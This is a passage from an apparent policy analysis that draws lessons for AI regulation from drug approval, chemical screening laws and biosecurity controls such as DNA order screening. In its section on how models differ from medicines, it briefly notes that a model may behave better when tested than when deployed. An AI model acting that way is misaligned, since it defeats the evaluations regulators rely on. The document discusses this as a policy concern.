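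The evidence on useless drugs is mixed. Peltzman checked the result against the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, counting a drug as useless if it might not work or had a cheaper, equally good alternative. Such drugs made up 16 of 80 new drugs before the amendments and 9 of 94 afterward, so their share fell by about half. But in dollars, waste remained about a third of the surplus, because the surplus shrank too.

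*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas criticizes Peltzman for attributing to regulation everything his model couldn't explain. Scientists might have been running out of easy discoveries, and companies and doctors might have become more cautious after thalidomide, whatever the law required. Better toxicology also made testing more expensive.

To separate these causes, the three economists compared the United States with Britain, which didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen as much as Britain's without the regulation, then the regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Their fuller estimates are that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, more than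 a third of the total increase. Peltzman was probably right that the rules greatly reduced innovation, but wrong to blame them for the entire drop.

The British data are also useful for AI policy because in 1963 Britain began reviewing drugs for safety before they were sold. Grabowski and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in research productivity from that change. One of their estimates was a fall of about 30%, but with only eleven years of data they couldn't distinguish it from zero. This is weak evidence that a safety review reduces research productivity less than a review that also demands proof of effectiveness. An AI law could leave out proof of effectiveness, since a useless model doesn't threaten public safety.

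None of these figures measures how many injuries the 1962 rules prevented. Peltzman studied safety separately and, according to Seidman, concluded that the rules had so far produced no significant safety benefit. But that conclusion depended on guesses about how often disasters like thalidomide would have occurred without the rules.

### Drugs that arrived late

Critics called the delay in getting new medicines to American patients the "drug lag". The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and examined the medical evidence on most of the ones that differed. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being cautious. Two heart drugs sold only in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol, suited some patients with asthma better than the American alternative did.

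One of these examples, practolol, later proved harmful. It damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Americans avoided that harm because the drug was late. Wardell was comparing the overall benefits and harms of many drugs, so this case doesn't refute him, but a regulator in 1971 couldn't have known which of the missing drugs was the dangerous one.

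The FDA at first denied that there was a lag. In 1973 an official told a Senate subcommittee that doctors could treat every condition as safely and effectively in the United States as anywhere else. The next year, the head of the agency's Bureau of Drugs retracted that claim. Staff told Seidman that one official who could block heart drugs had been so suspicious of manufacturers that the agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

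Officials also had a reason to be slow. The FDA's commissioner complained that Congress had never held a hearing about the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticized approvals were too frequent to count. Sunstein's argument about visible and invisible victims would predict this bias, and an AI regulator would probably face it too.

### Deadlines and safety

Since 1992, the FDA has accepted review deadlines in agreements with the drug industry. Its average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In a 2008 study of whether reviewers were rushing, Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had a 14% chance of later safety problems, compared with 3% for other drugs.

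The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five serious warnings but said the agency had missed many too. *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, from KFF Health News, reports that the corrected data still showed the link, although the rate for the other drugs rose to 5%. The argument continued over a larger study in 2012. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, says that study contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations.

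The link is therefore uncertain, but it should worry anyone who wants short holds on AI models. A deadline may push a reviewer to approve a model in the last week without resolving every doubt, which is another reason to let the regulator extend a hold.

### No right to an unapproved drug

In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a patient advocacy group argued that terminally ill adults with no other treatment had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed Phase I trials but were not yet approved. A panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2006, but the full court reversed that decision by eight votes to two. It held that access to experimental drugs was not a fundamental right rooted in the country's history and traditions, so the government needed only a rational basis for restricting it. The court found that protecting patients from drugs of unknown safety met that standard.

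A company that wanted an unapproved AI model for its own work would have a weaker claim than these patients, who were trying to save their lives. *Abigail Alliance* therefore makes it unlikely that users could defeat an approval law by claiming a due process right to the product. The court didn't decide whether such a law would violate free speech, because nobody argued that taking a drug was expression. It also left Congress free to change the rule. In 2018, Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses take unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission once the drugs have completed Phase I trials.

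### How a model differs from a medicine

Carpenter and Ezell see approval regulation as essentially a combination of required tests and a veto. Companies test more thoroughly because they need approval, and the regulator can set standards for the tests because nobody can sell without them. In their view, the system works for medicines because officials can define the product, measure its risks, observe what companies do and enforce a ban.

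A drug is easy to define because its molecule stays the same. If a thousand patients take it, doctors can combine the patients' experiences to learn about one product. An AI model can change after approval through new tools, different safeguards or further training of the kind that produced GLM-5.3. Some changes make a model less capable. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic's Fable returned after its shutdown in 2026 with new safeguards and routed more requests to weaker models.

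Drug law offers a partial answer, since the elixir was a modified version of a safe drug. An AI law could similarly require a new review when a developer changes a model enough to raise its scores on dangerous tasks. This could work for hosted models, where the developer controls every change. With open weights, strangers can change the model, so a regulator would have to approve every version they could plausibly make.

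The risks of medicines are also easier to measure than those of AI models. Toxicologists know that many drugs harm the liver, and they have standard ways to detect the damage. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be about 95% confident that the reaction affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. AI developers can't run an equivalent trial with 3,000 people who want to commit terrorism. Carpenter and Ezell add that testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before 2008, for example, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions but didn't test for a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does in use.

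AI tests resemble surrogate endpoints, because they measure something that might predict the harm people fear. The surrogate is fairly good for hacking, because a model that writes a working exploit for a real browser has done most of what an attacker needs. It is much less reliable for biology, because written tests and laboratory work have given very different results. A regulator in 2026 could therefore defend an approval test for hacking more easily than one for biological weapons, even though the possible harm from biological weapons is greater.

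Regulators can observe drug companies because each human trial needs permission, and because hospitals, outside statisticians and insurers are usually involved. Governments watch banks even more closely, with more than 60,000 examiners by Carpenter and Ezell's count. Only a few companies train the largest frontier AI models, in data centers that are hard to hide, which makes oversight easier. But those companies do much of their testing privately, and modifying an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one.

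Use before release is a particular problem with AI. A failed drug usually sits on a shelf, where it can do little damage, but thieves could steal an unreleased AI model and use it immediately. The developer may also use it internally long before applying to release it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before large training runs or other development work. The closest equivalent in drug law is the requirement that companies get permission before testing a drug in people. Congress added it only after the casual distribution of thalidomide.

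A ban on a drug is enforceable mainly because doctors won't prescribe it, pharmacists won't dispense it and insurers won't pay for it. Nuclear reactors and airliners, which also need government approval, are difficult to build in secret. The government can enforce a ban on a hosted American model too, as Fable's sudden shutdown showed, but probably not one on weights published in China. A ban that some people evade is also less useful for AI. A drug ban still protects 95% of patients if the other 5% get hold of the drug, whereas the 5% of criminals who get hold of a banned model can attack people who never used it.

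Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of frontier AI may not exist yet. They consider enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk the biggest obstacles. Tests of hacking ability have improved since they wrote in 2024, but enforcement has arguably become harder, because open models now follow the best closed ones within months.

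### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

The comparison does not require AI models to resemble medicines in every way. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in a 2024 report on the FDA that the agency's power comes largely from controlling entry to the market, and that it makes companies produce information they would otherwise not have. Sexton's memo for Third Way likewise calls for someone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it. The record on follow-up studies supports this approach, because companies that had already won approval did not finish most of the research they had promised. A regulator that wants test results should therefore ask for them before it approves a release.

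Requiring approval before release could push people toward worse products. Mulligan argues that cost-benefit studies of the FDA are incomplete unless they count the unsafe or ineffective treatments people use while waiting for an approved one. Companies waiting for an American model might turn to a foreign open model with weaker safeguards.

The Cato Institute shares Castro's worry about political abuse, and adds that industry could capture an agency with the power to approve models. It says the FDA could likewise impose extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. Drug regulation gives some support to both fears. Peltzman estimated that the 1962 rules cost consumers about $50 million a year by weakening competition, and one official's suspicions were apparently enough to delay heart drugs for years.

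But the Cato Institute considers the informal system of 2026 even worse. The FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds under a law that Congress wrote, while Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to get the export controls lifted. The institute therefore wants Congress to create a system with clear limits, though not one modeled on the FDA. It objects most strongly to broad discretion. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring outside scientists to review any refusal, so that no single official could block a model indefinitely.

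Carpenter and Ezell suggest developing AI regulation gradually, as happened with medicines. The federal drug law of 1906 let officials inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but companies didn't need permission to sell them. Approval in its current form came in 1962, after scientists had developed better trials. Lighter testing and reporting requirements could now help regulators learn which AI tests predict real harm. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might leave no chance to learn from the first disaster. Congress passed both of its major drug laws after people had died, but in each case the deaths had stopped once doctors stopped giving out the drug.

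## What does the screening of new chemicals show?

In 2016, Congress barred companies from making a new chemical until the EPA reaches a decision on it. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 had let them proceed unless the EPA objected in time. Congress made the same change for drugs in 1962, but chemicals are a closer comparison for AI in one respect, because the EPA reviews only their safety and not whether they work.

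### When silence meant yes

Under the 1976 law, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it made or imported a new chemical. Bloomberg Environment explains that the company could start production if the EPA didn't identify a problem and act within that time. The company didn't have to run any minimum set of safety tests first. EPA staff often had to guess how toxic a chemical was from its resemblance to other chemicals.

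Companies filed 40,151 of these notices between 1979 and June 2016, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. The agency made a formal finding about risk for only about 20% of new chemical submissions and dropped the rest, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

When staff dropped a case, they may have looked at the chemical and seen no reason to object. The advocacy group Toxic-Free Future acknowledges in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* that the EPA blocked or restricted some new chemicals every year. But nobody had to record why a dropped chemical was safe, so no one can tell from the files how many were harmless and how many the agency lacked the evidence to stop.

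### When silence means no

Since June 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding on every new chemical. If the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, the agency must restrict or ban it. If the agency has too little information, it must issue an order that limits the chemical in the meantime. The company can start production without restrictions only if the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk.

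The EPA still has 90 days to make its finding, which it can extend to 180. If it misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company has to keep waiting. JD Supra's *TSCA Reform* notes that the EPA must still make the finding.

The EPA estimates that this change increased its workload about fivefold. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that from 2017 through 2022 the EPA typically finished less than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. The EPA completed 1,163 reviews in that period, and the share that took 181 days or more ranged from 53% to 90%, according to the National Law Review.

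| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions that require a finding about risk | Only those the EPA chose, about 20% | All |
| Volume of notices | About 620 filed a year (2010–2015) | About 190 reviews completed a year (2017–2022) |
| If the EPA is silent after 90 days | Production may begin | Production must wait |

The volumes aren't strictly comparable, because one counts filings and the other completed reviews. Some companies may have stopped filing once the process became harder. But a fifth of 620 is about 120, so the EPA now seems to make more findings each year than it used to, while far fewer chemicals get through review.

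Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog of new chemical submissions at 571 on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January. *The Foundation Is Set* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, counts 444, apparently because it includes fewer types of filing. About 92% of those 444 had passed the 90-day deadline, and more than 300 had waited over a year. At its average pace from 2017 to 2022, the EPA would need more than two years to clear them, even if it received no new notices.

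The industry blames the way the EPA has applied the law. Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, a coalition of advocacy groups, replied early on that the new test naturally led to more restrictions, and that the EPA had complained of errors in many notices. Both could be right. Congress required a finding on every chemical but didn't require companies to submit a minimum set of data, so the EPA may have too little data to support any finding. It can order more tests, but that also takes time.

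Critics of the EPA's review backlog have an advantage in Congress because delays are easy to count, while nobody can count the illnesses that a stricter review prevents. A House draft of January 2026 would make it harder for the EPA to request more time (Borst, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*, 2026). Environmental groups called the Senate draft that followed in February "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*, 2026). In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

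Copying one change in the House draft into an AI law would be a serious mistake. The EPA currently has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a chemical. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would narrow this to uses "reasonably foreseen as more likely than not". That may be sensible for a paint solvent. But hardly anyone who uses an AI model will try to make a weapon with it, so a regulator limited to probable uses might have to ignore the main reason for reviewing the model.

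### Asbestos and the burden of proof

The 1976 law left tens of thousands of existing chemicals on the market. The EPA could still restrict them, but it had to prove its case for each one, which was hard to do, as it found with asbestos.

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products that contained asbestos. Although everyone agreed that asbestos causes cancer, the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). At the time, TSCA required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately. The court found that the agency had compared a ban with doing nothing, without properly considering measures in between, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. It also found that the EPA hadn't adequately studied whether the substitutes were dangerous.

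The court also objected to the costs. By the EPA's own estimates, banning asbestos pipe would have saved three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million per life. The EPA had to defend the ban product by product, and its case was much weaker for some products than for asbestos as a whole.

The part of the ban that survived covered flooring felt, rollboard, some kinds of paper and any new use of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*. ELR's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) reports that the court later clarified that the surviving ban applied only to products that nobody was making, importing or processing on the day the EPA issued the rule. Asbestos was equally carcinogenic in old and new products, but for the old ones the EPA had to weigh manufacturers, customers and replacement costs against the lives it hoped to save.

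The agency then gave up on bans under the old law, according to Rothschild (2024). The 2016 amendment removed the "least burdensome" requirement. It also barred the EPA from considering costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though the agency still considers them when choosing how to address it. In March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

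That ban has survived a court challenge without the court approving the evidence for it. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, dismissed every challenge on November 19 because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members. The chemical industry had argued that the ban went too far, while a union and health groups said it didn't go far enough. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal.

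Two months earlier, the same court had rejected a similar rule on its merits. The EPA had found in 2020 that methylene chloride, a solvent, posed an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses it examined. In *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the court canceled both that finding and the restrictions the EPA based on it in 2024, citing legal errors and a lack of substantial evidence (Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, 2026). TSCA's "substantial evidence" test is stricter than the usual test for agency decisions (Bergeson, *The East Fork Decision*, 2026). If an AI law used the same words, courts could defer less to its regulator's scientific predictions than they normally would.

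### No data, no market

The European Union makes companies supply the data first. Under its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", prohibits making or selling the substance in the EU without the required registration.

Companies must provide more data as the volume of a chemical rises. At one tonne, a company reports basic properties and the results of relatively simple toxicity tests. At 10 tonnes, it must add a safety assessment. Further requirements, including expensive long-term studies of effects such as those on fertility, start at 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

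Registering a chemical doesn't mean the agency has approved it. The agency first checks only that the file is complete, and the regulation expressly excludes the quality of the data from this check. If the agency doesn't object within three weeks, the company may go ahead. Before 2016, the United States also let companies go ahead if the regulator didn't object, but under this regulation a company must first hand over its test results.

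Authorisation is a separate and much stricter process for substances of very high concern, such as some carcinogens. Once a substance on the EU's authorisation list passes a set date, companies can't use any amount of it without permission from the European Commission. An applicant must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, while the authorisation list has only about 60 entries.

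The weakness of registration is that a complete file can still be inadequate. In 2018, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the files it examined on the highest-volume substances didn't meet the data requirements. The EU later raised the minimum share of files that the European Chemicals Agency must check in depth from 5% to 20%. The European Commission planned to propose a broader revision of REACH by the end of 2025, but its review board rejected the supporting analysis that September, and the proposal was delayed.

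Unlike the United States, the EU didn't exempt existing chemicals. It gave companies until 2010 to register the substances they produced in the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous ones, and until 2013 or 2018 to register the rest.

### What an AI law could borrow

An AI law could require developers to register many models and get approval for a few. Every developer of a frontier model would file results from a standard set of tests, and could release the model after a short wait unless the regulator objected. Models that scored high on tests of dangerous abilities would need further experiments and the regulator's explicit approval. The regulator could then spend most of its time on the models that raised concerns.

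The German findings suggest that a regulator should check the content of a file as well as its completeness. A developer might, for example, test only the version of a model that refuses dangerous requests and still fill in every part of the form. The EU can inspect a chemical file years later and demand the missing study, but someone has to read a file on open weights carefully before the release.

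Regulators can check both a chemical's tonnage and the computing power used to train an AI model, but the two measure different things. Tonnage is a rough guide to how many people will come into contact with a chemical, but a poor guide to how poisonous it is. Computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do. It doesn't measure how many people will have the model, so a model with 50 vetted users falls into the same tier as one trained with the same computing power whose weights anybody can download.

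Tonnage also keeps up with the product, because a company moves into a higher tier as its sales grow. A computing threshold that developers check only once can miss later changes, such as the further training that produced GLM-5.3, and small models distilled from larger ones. The EU lists very dangerous chemicals however small their volume. Similarly, an AI law could use computing power to decide who must run the first tests, and the test results to decide everything after that.

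Exempting existing models could delay the switch to safer ones. Under chemical law, a manufacturer may keep using an old solvent with known dangers because a safer replacement is still awaiting EPA review. Businesses might likewise keep using an old AI model with weak safeguards while a better protected one waits for review. Congress could copy the European deadlines for existing hosted models, starting with the most capable, but that wouldn't work for open models already in circulation.

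A backlog would be far more damaging for AI than for chemicals. Suppose a regulator can review 10 models a year and developers submit 15. After two years, 10 models are waiting, which is a year's work. A useful chemical may sell for decades, so a year's delay takes up a small part of its time on the market. But open models tend to catch up with the best closed ones in well under a year, so a frontier model that waited that long would be nearly worthless when it came out. The delay would in effect ban the model, even though no official had found it dangerous.

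The American remedy for missed deadlines, refunding the fee, isn't a good one to copy. Fees pay for about a quarter of the EPA's chemicals program, according to the American Chemistry Council, so refunds take money from an agency that is already behind. The fee income also depends on Congress. The EPA's authority to collect fees was only weeks from expiring when Congress extended it in a stopgap spending law, as Bergeson reports in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

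A better default would depend on the kind of release. If the regulator missed its deadline, the developer could open hosted access but would still have to hold back the weights. Hosted access is safer to allow by default because a mistake about it is easier to correct.

### Chemicals don't copy themselves

A chemical release can be as permanent as an AI release, in the sense that some chemicals last a very long time. Old buildings still contain asbestos, for example, and Gelman points out that the 2024 ban doesn't regulate that asbestos.

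Every new tonne of a chemical needs raw materials, a factory and somebody to ship it, so a ban can stop further supply even when it comes 35 years late. The United States could therefore still prevent some of the harm from asbestos after allowing it onto the market. A late ban on published model weights would do far less, because anyone with a copy can make more almost for free.

The amount released also matters less for AI than for chemicals. A factory that leaks a kilogram of a toxic chemical usually does much less damage than one that leaks a tonne, which is part of why volume thresholds work for chemicals. That reasoning doesn't apply to model weights, because a single copy contains everything the model can do.

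## What do controls on dangerous biological materials show?

Unlike chemicals, viruses and bacteria make copies of themselves, so an escape from a laboratory can be permanent. In 1977, a type of flu that had disappeared 20 years earlier began circulating again. It was so similar to old samples that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and it kept infecting people for more than 30 years. Published methods are also hard to take back, so biology is the closest precedent for the irreversibility of releasing AI.

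### Controls on samples

In 1995, a white supremacist in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by mail from a laboratory supplier. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud in placing the order. In 1996, Congress directed the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. After somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress restricted who could have access to these agents, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts. A 2002 law extended the controls to possession and use.

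The rules cover several dozen "select agents", including anthrax and the Ebola virus. A laboratory must register before it can hold one, and the government must approve each transfer in advance. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports that it denied access to 18 people in 2024. Inspectors can stop a laboratory's work if they find a serious breach. Possessing a listed agent without registering can bring up to five years in prison. These duties apply no matter who funds the laboratory.

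The program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. That looks much better than the EPA's record on new chemicals, but inspectors have an easier job. They only have to check how a laboratory handles agents already listed as dangerous, while an AI regulator would have to work out how dangerous each new model is.

Background checks can also fail. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a researcher at an Army laboratory who was allowed to work with the bacteria. AI developers face the same problem with model weights, because an employee with legitimate access could copy them.

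Scientists have worried about the burden of the rules since they took effect. *Pathogen Security* summarizes Casadevall and Relman's suggestion that the rules might hinder research on vaccines and treatments and so leave society more vulnerable. A later executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, acknowledged concern that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research". The order also created a top tier for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

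The best-known attempt to measure the cost of the rules is a 2010 study by Beatrice Dias and colleagues, who counted papers on anthrax and Ebola. They found that more scientists published on these agents after 2002, but research spending per paper rose two- to fivefold. The rules probably explain only part of this. Congress greatly increased biodefense funding after the anthrax letters, and some of that money would have produced fewer papers per dollar under any rules.

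A badly drafted definition can cover harmless things along with dangerous ones. In 2004, Congress made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life, to make the smallpox virus without authorization. The law defined the virus partly by genetic similarity, and Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, explain that this arguably included the harmless relative used as the smallpox vaccine. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended repealing the provision. An AI law that defined dangerous models by their resemblance to a known dangerous one could also cover models that developers built for defense.

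### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity faced a harder question in 2011, when two teams with US government funding wanted to publish research on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu.

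In December, the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed those details to recognize dangerous mutations in wild viruses. If the journals withheld the details, the government would also have needed a way to share them with scientists who had a legitimate use for them, and no such system existed. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in September.

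In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments, and the pause lasted a year. In March, the board reviewed revised papers and new information, including evidence that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. It then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within a few months.

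The board could only advise, but the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before sending the paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court later set that ruling aside without deciding whether the government could demand a license. In the United States, a similar order to withhold a paper would also have faced constitutional limits on blocking publication.

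By the time anyone reviewed the bird flu papers, researchers had already made the viruses and written up the methods. The reviewers could only choose between publishing information they considered dangerous and trying to suppress something that many people already knew. A government that first examines an AI model the week before its weights go online is slightly better placed, since the developer may still hold the only copy. But the developer has already spent the money on training, and somebody may have stolen the weights.

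### From reviewing papers to refusing funds

After the dispute, the US government focused on which experiments to fund. A 2012 policy required agencies to review work that could make any of 15 listed agents more dangerous. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, once the health department had a process for reviewing such proposals.

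A broader 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026.

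The new policy bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. When a project might fall under the ban, an independent body must review it first, ideally within 90 days. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review panels. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

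Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, while the new one is based on what an experiment might produce. The new approach covers pathogens that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to apply. An article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter oversight, says the policy could be too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and they remain suspended.

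Legislators writing an AI law have to make the same choice. A list of forbidden results on particular tests would be clear but soon out of date, whereas developers wouldn't know what a ban on "dangerous capabilities" covered. The policy's definition of potentially dangerous research is worth copying. It includes research if experts would expect a bad outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider one possible but highly unlikely. For a dual-use product, that threshold works much better than the "more likely than not" test in the House chemicals draft.

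The policy relies heavily on researchers to classify their own work. The review body may audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their projects raise no concern, so a false statement has at least a 75% chance of escaping a random audit. The risk of an audit may be enough to deter a university that depends on federal grants. It would be far too weak a control for open-weight models, because an audit after publication would come too late.

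The policy's other big limit is its dependence on federal funding. Its first footnote states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new statute. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report their privately funded work of this kind, but those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. The same approach would miss a much larger share of frontier AI development, since private investors fund most of it.

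### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University announced that they had built a working poliovirus without starting from a live one. They used its published genetic sequence and pieces of DNA that anyone could buy. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, called it a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing". A published sequence had become nearly as useful as a sample of the virus, provided that a company would supply the DNA.

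Some DNA companies had already begun to screen their orders. They compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and if it matches one, they ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. But in 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a fragment of smallpox DNA, which the supplier delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped choose a fragment that was as harmless as possible.

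Voluntary screening put careful companies at a disadvantage because DNA prices were falling and paying experts to examine suspicious matches was expensive. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper system that didn't use experts. Epstein and colleagues recount that critics said it would catch less than many companies' existing methods, and that the manufacturers withdrew it within months. Pressure from other companies and scientists kept the standard from falling, but it couldn't make every company adopt one.

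The US government issued voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2010, partly because guidance was easier to update than a law. In April 2024, it told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. Trump's May 2025 executive order called for a replacement within 90 days, but the White House didn't issue one until November 5, 2026. The new policy will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group.

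The 2024 rules mostly let suppliers attest to their own compliance. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems and run its own tests on them. Suppliers must also check customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must generally not run any job that a verified system hasn't authorized.

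*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organizations make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. A funding condition therefore gives most suppliers a strong reason to screen, but gives much less reason to a supplier that sells only to private customers. A future president could also revoke the condition.

| Measure | Who must comply | Status in early December 2026 |
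|---|---|---|
| US national screening policy | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Issued in November 2026; full effect in October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | DNA suppliers, including those that sell to private customers | Pending since January 2026 |
| UK screening guidance | Nobody; it is voluntary | In use since October 2024; ministers are considering binding rules |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |

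S. 3741 would allow civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House has a related bill, H.R. 10197, and both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them by then. The EU proposal would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that one option in Britain is to amend existing laws to require screening.

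### How many suppliers screen

The evidence on this is thin. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders while smaller ones did so inconsistently, but they give no percentage. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cites tests in which several American companies filled orders that should have prompted questions. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests they think the current share is lower.

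Even a high percentage of compliant DNA suppliers could be misleading, because a terrorist has every reason to look for one that doesn't comply. The last few suppliers therefore matter more than their share of the market suggests, and they are the least likely to follow voluntary rules.

Large suppliers have asked for a mandate, since they already pay for screening and compete with companies that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules could also entrench big companies, which can absorb the cost more easily. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, answer that free screening software has made compliance much cheaper. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on a guess about how often attacks would happen without screening. If the benefits are proportional to that guess, screening would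 still just about pay for itself even if the true risk were 70% lower than assumed.

A mandate in one large country can also affect suppliers elsewhere. American customers buy roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. American AI rules would have less influence over a Chinese developer that gives its weights away, because it has no sales to lose.

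DNA screening resembles control of hosted access more than approval of a product, because it checks individual orders rather than whether synthetic DNA is safe in general. Suppliers sell most synthetic DNA with few questions and investigate the few customers who order something dangerous. The developer of a hosted model could likewise let it answer ordinary biology questions for everyone, but require proof of identity and a legitimate purpose before it helps with the riskiest work. Developers can't screen requests this way when people run open-weight models on their own computers, because they don't see the requests.

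### Is a model more like a sample or a paper?

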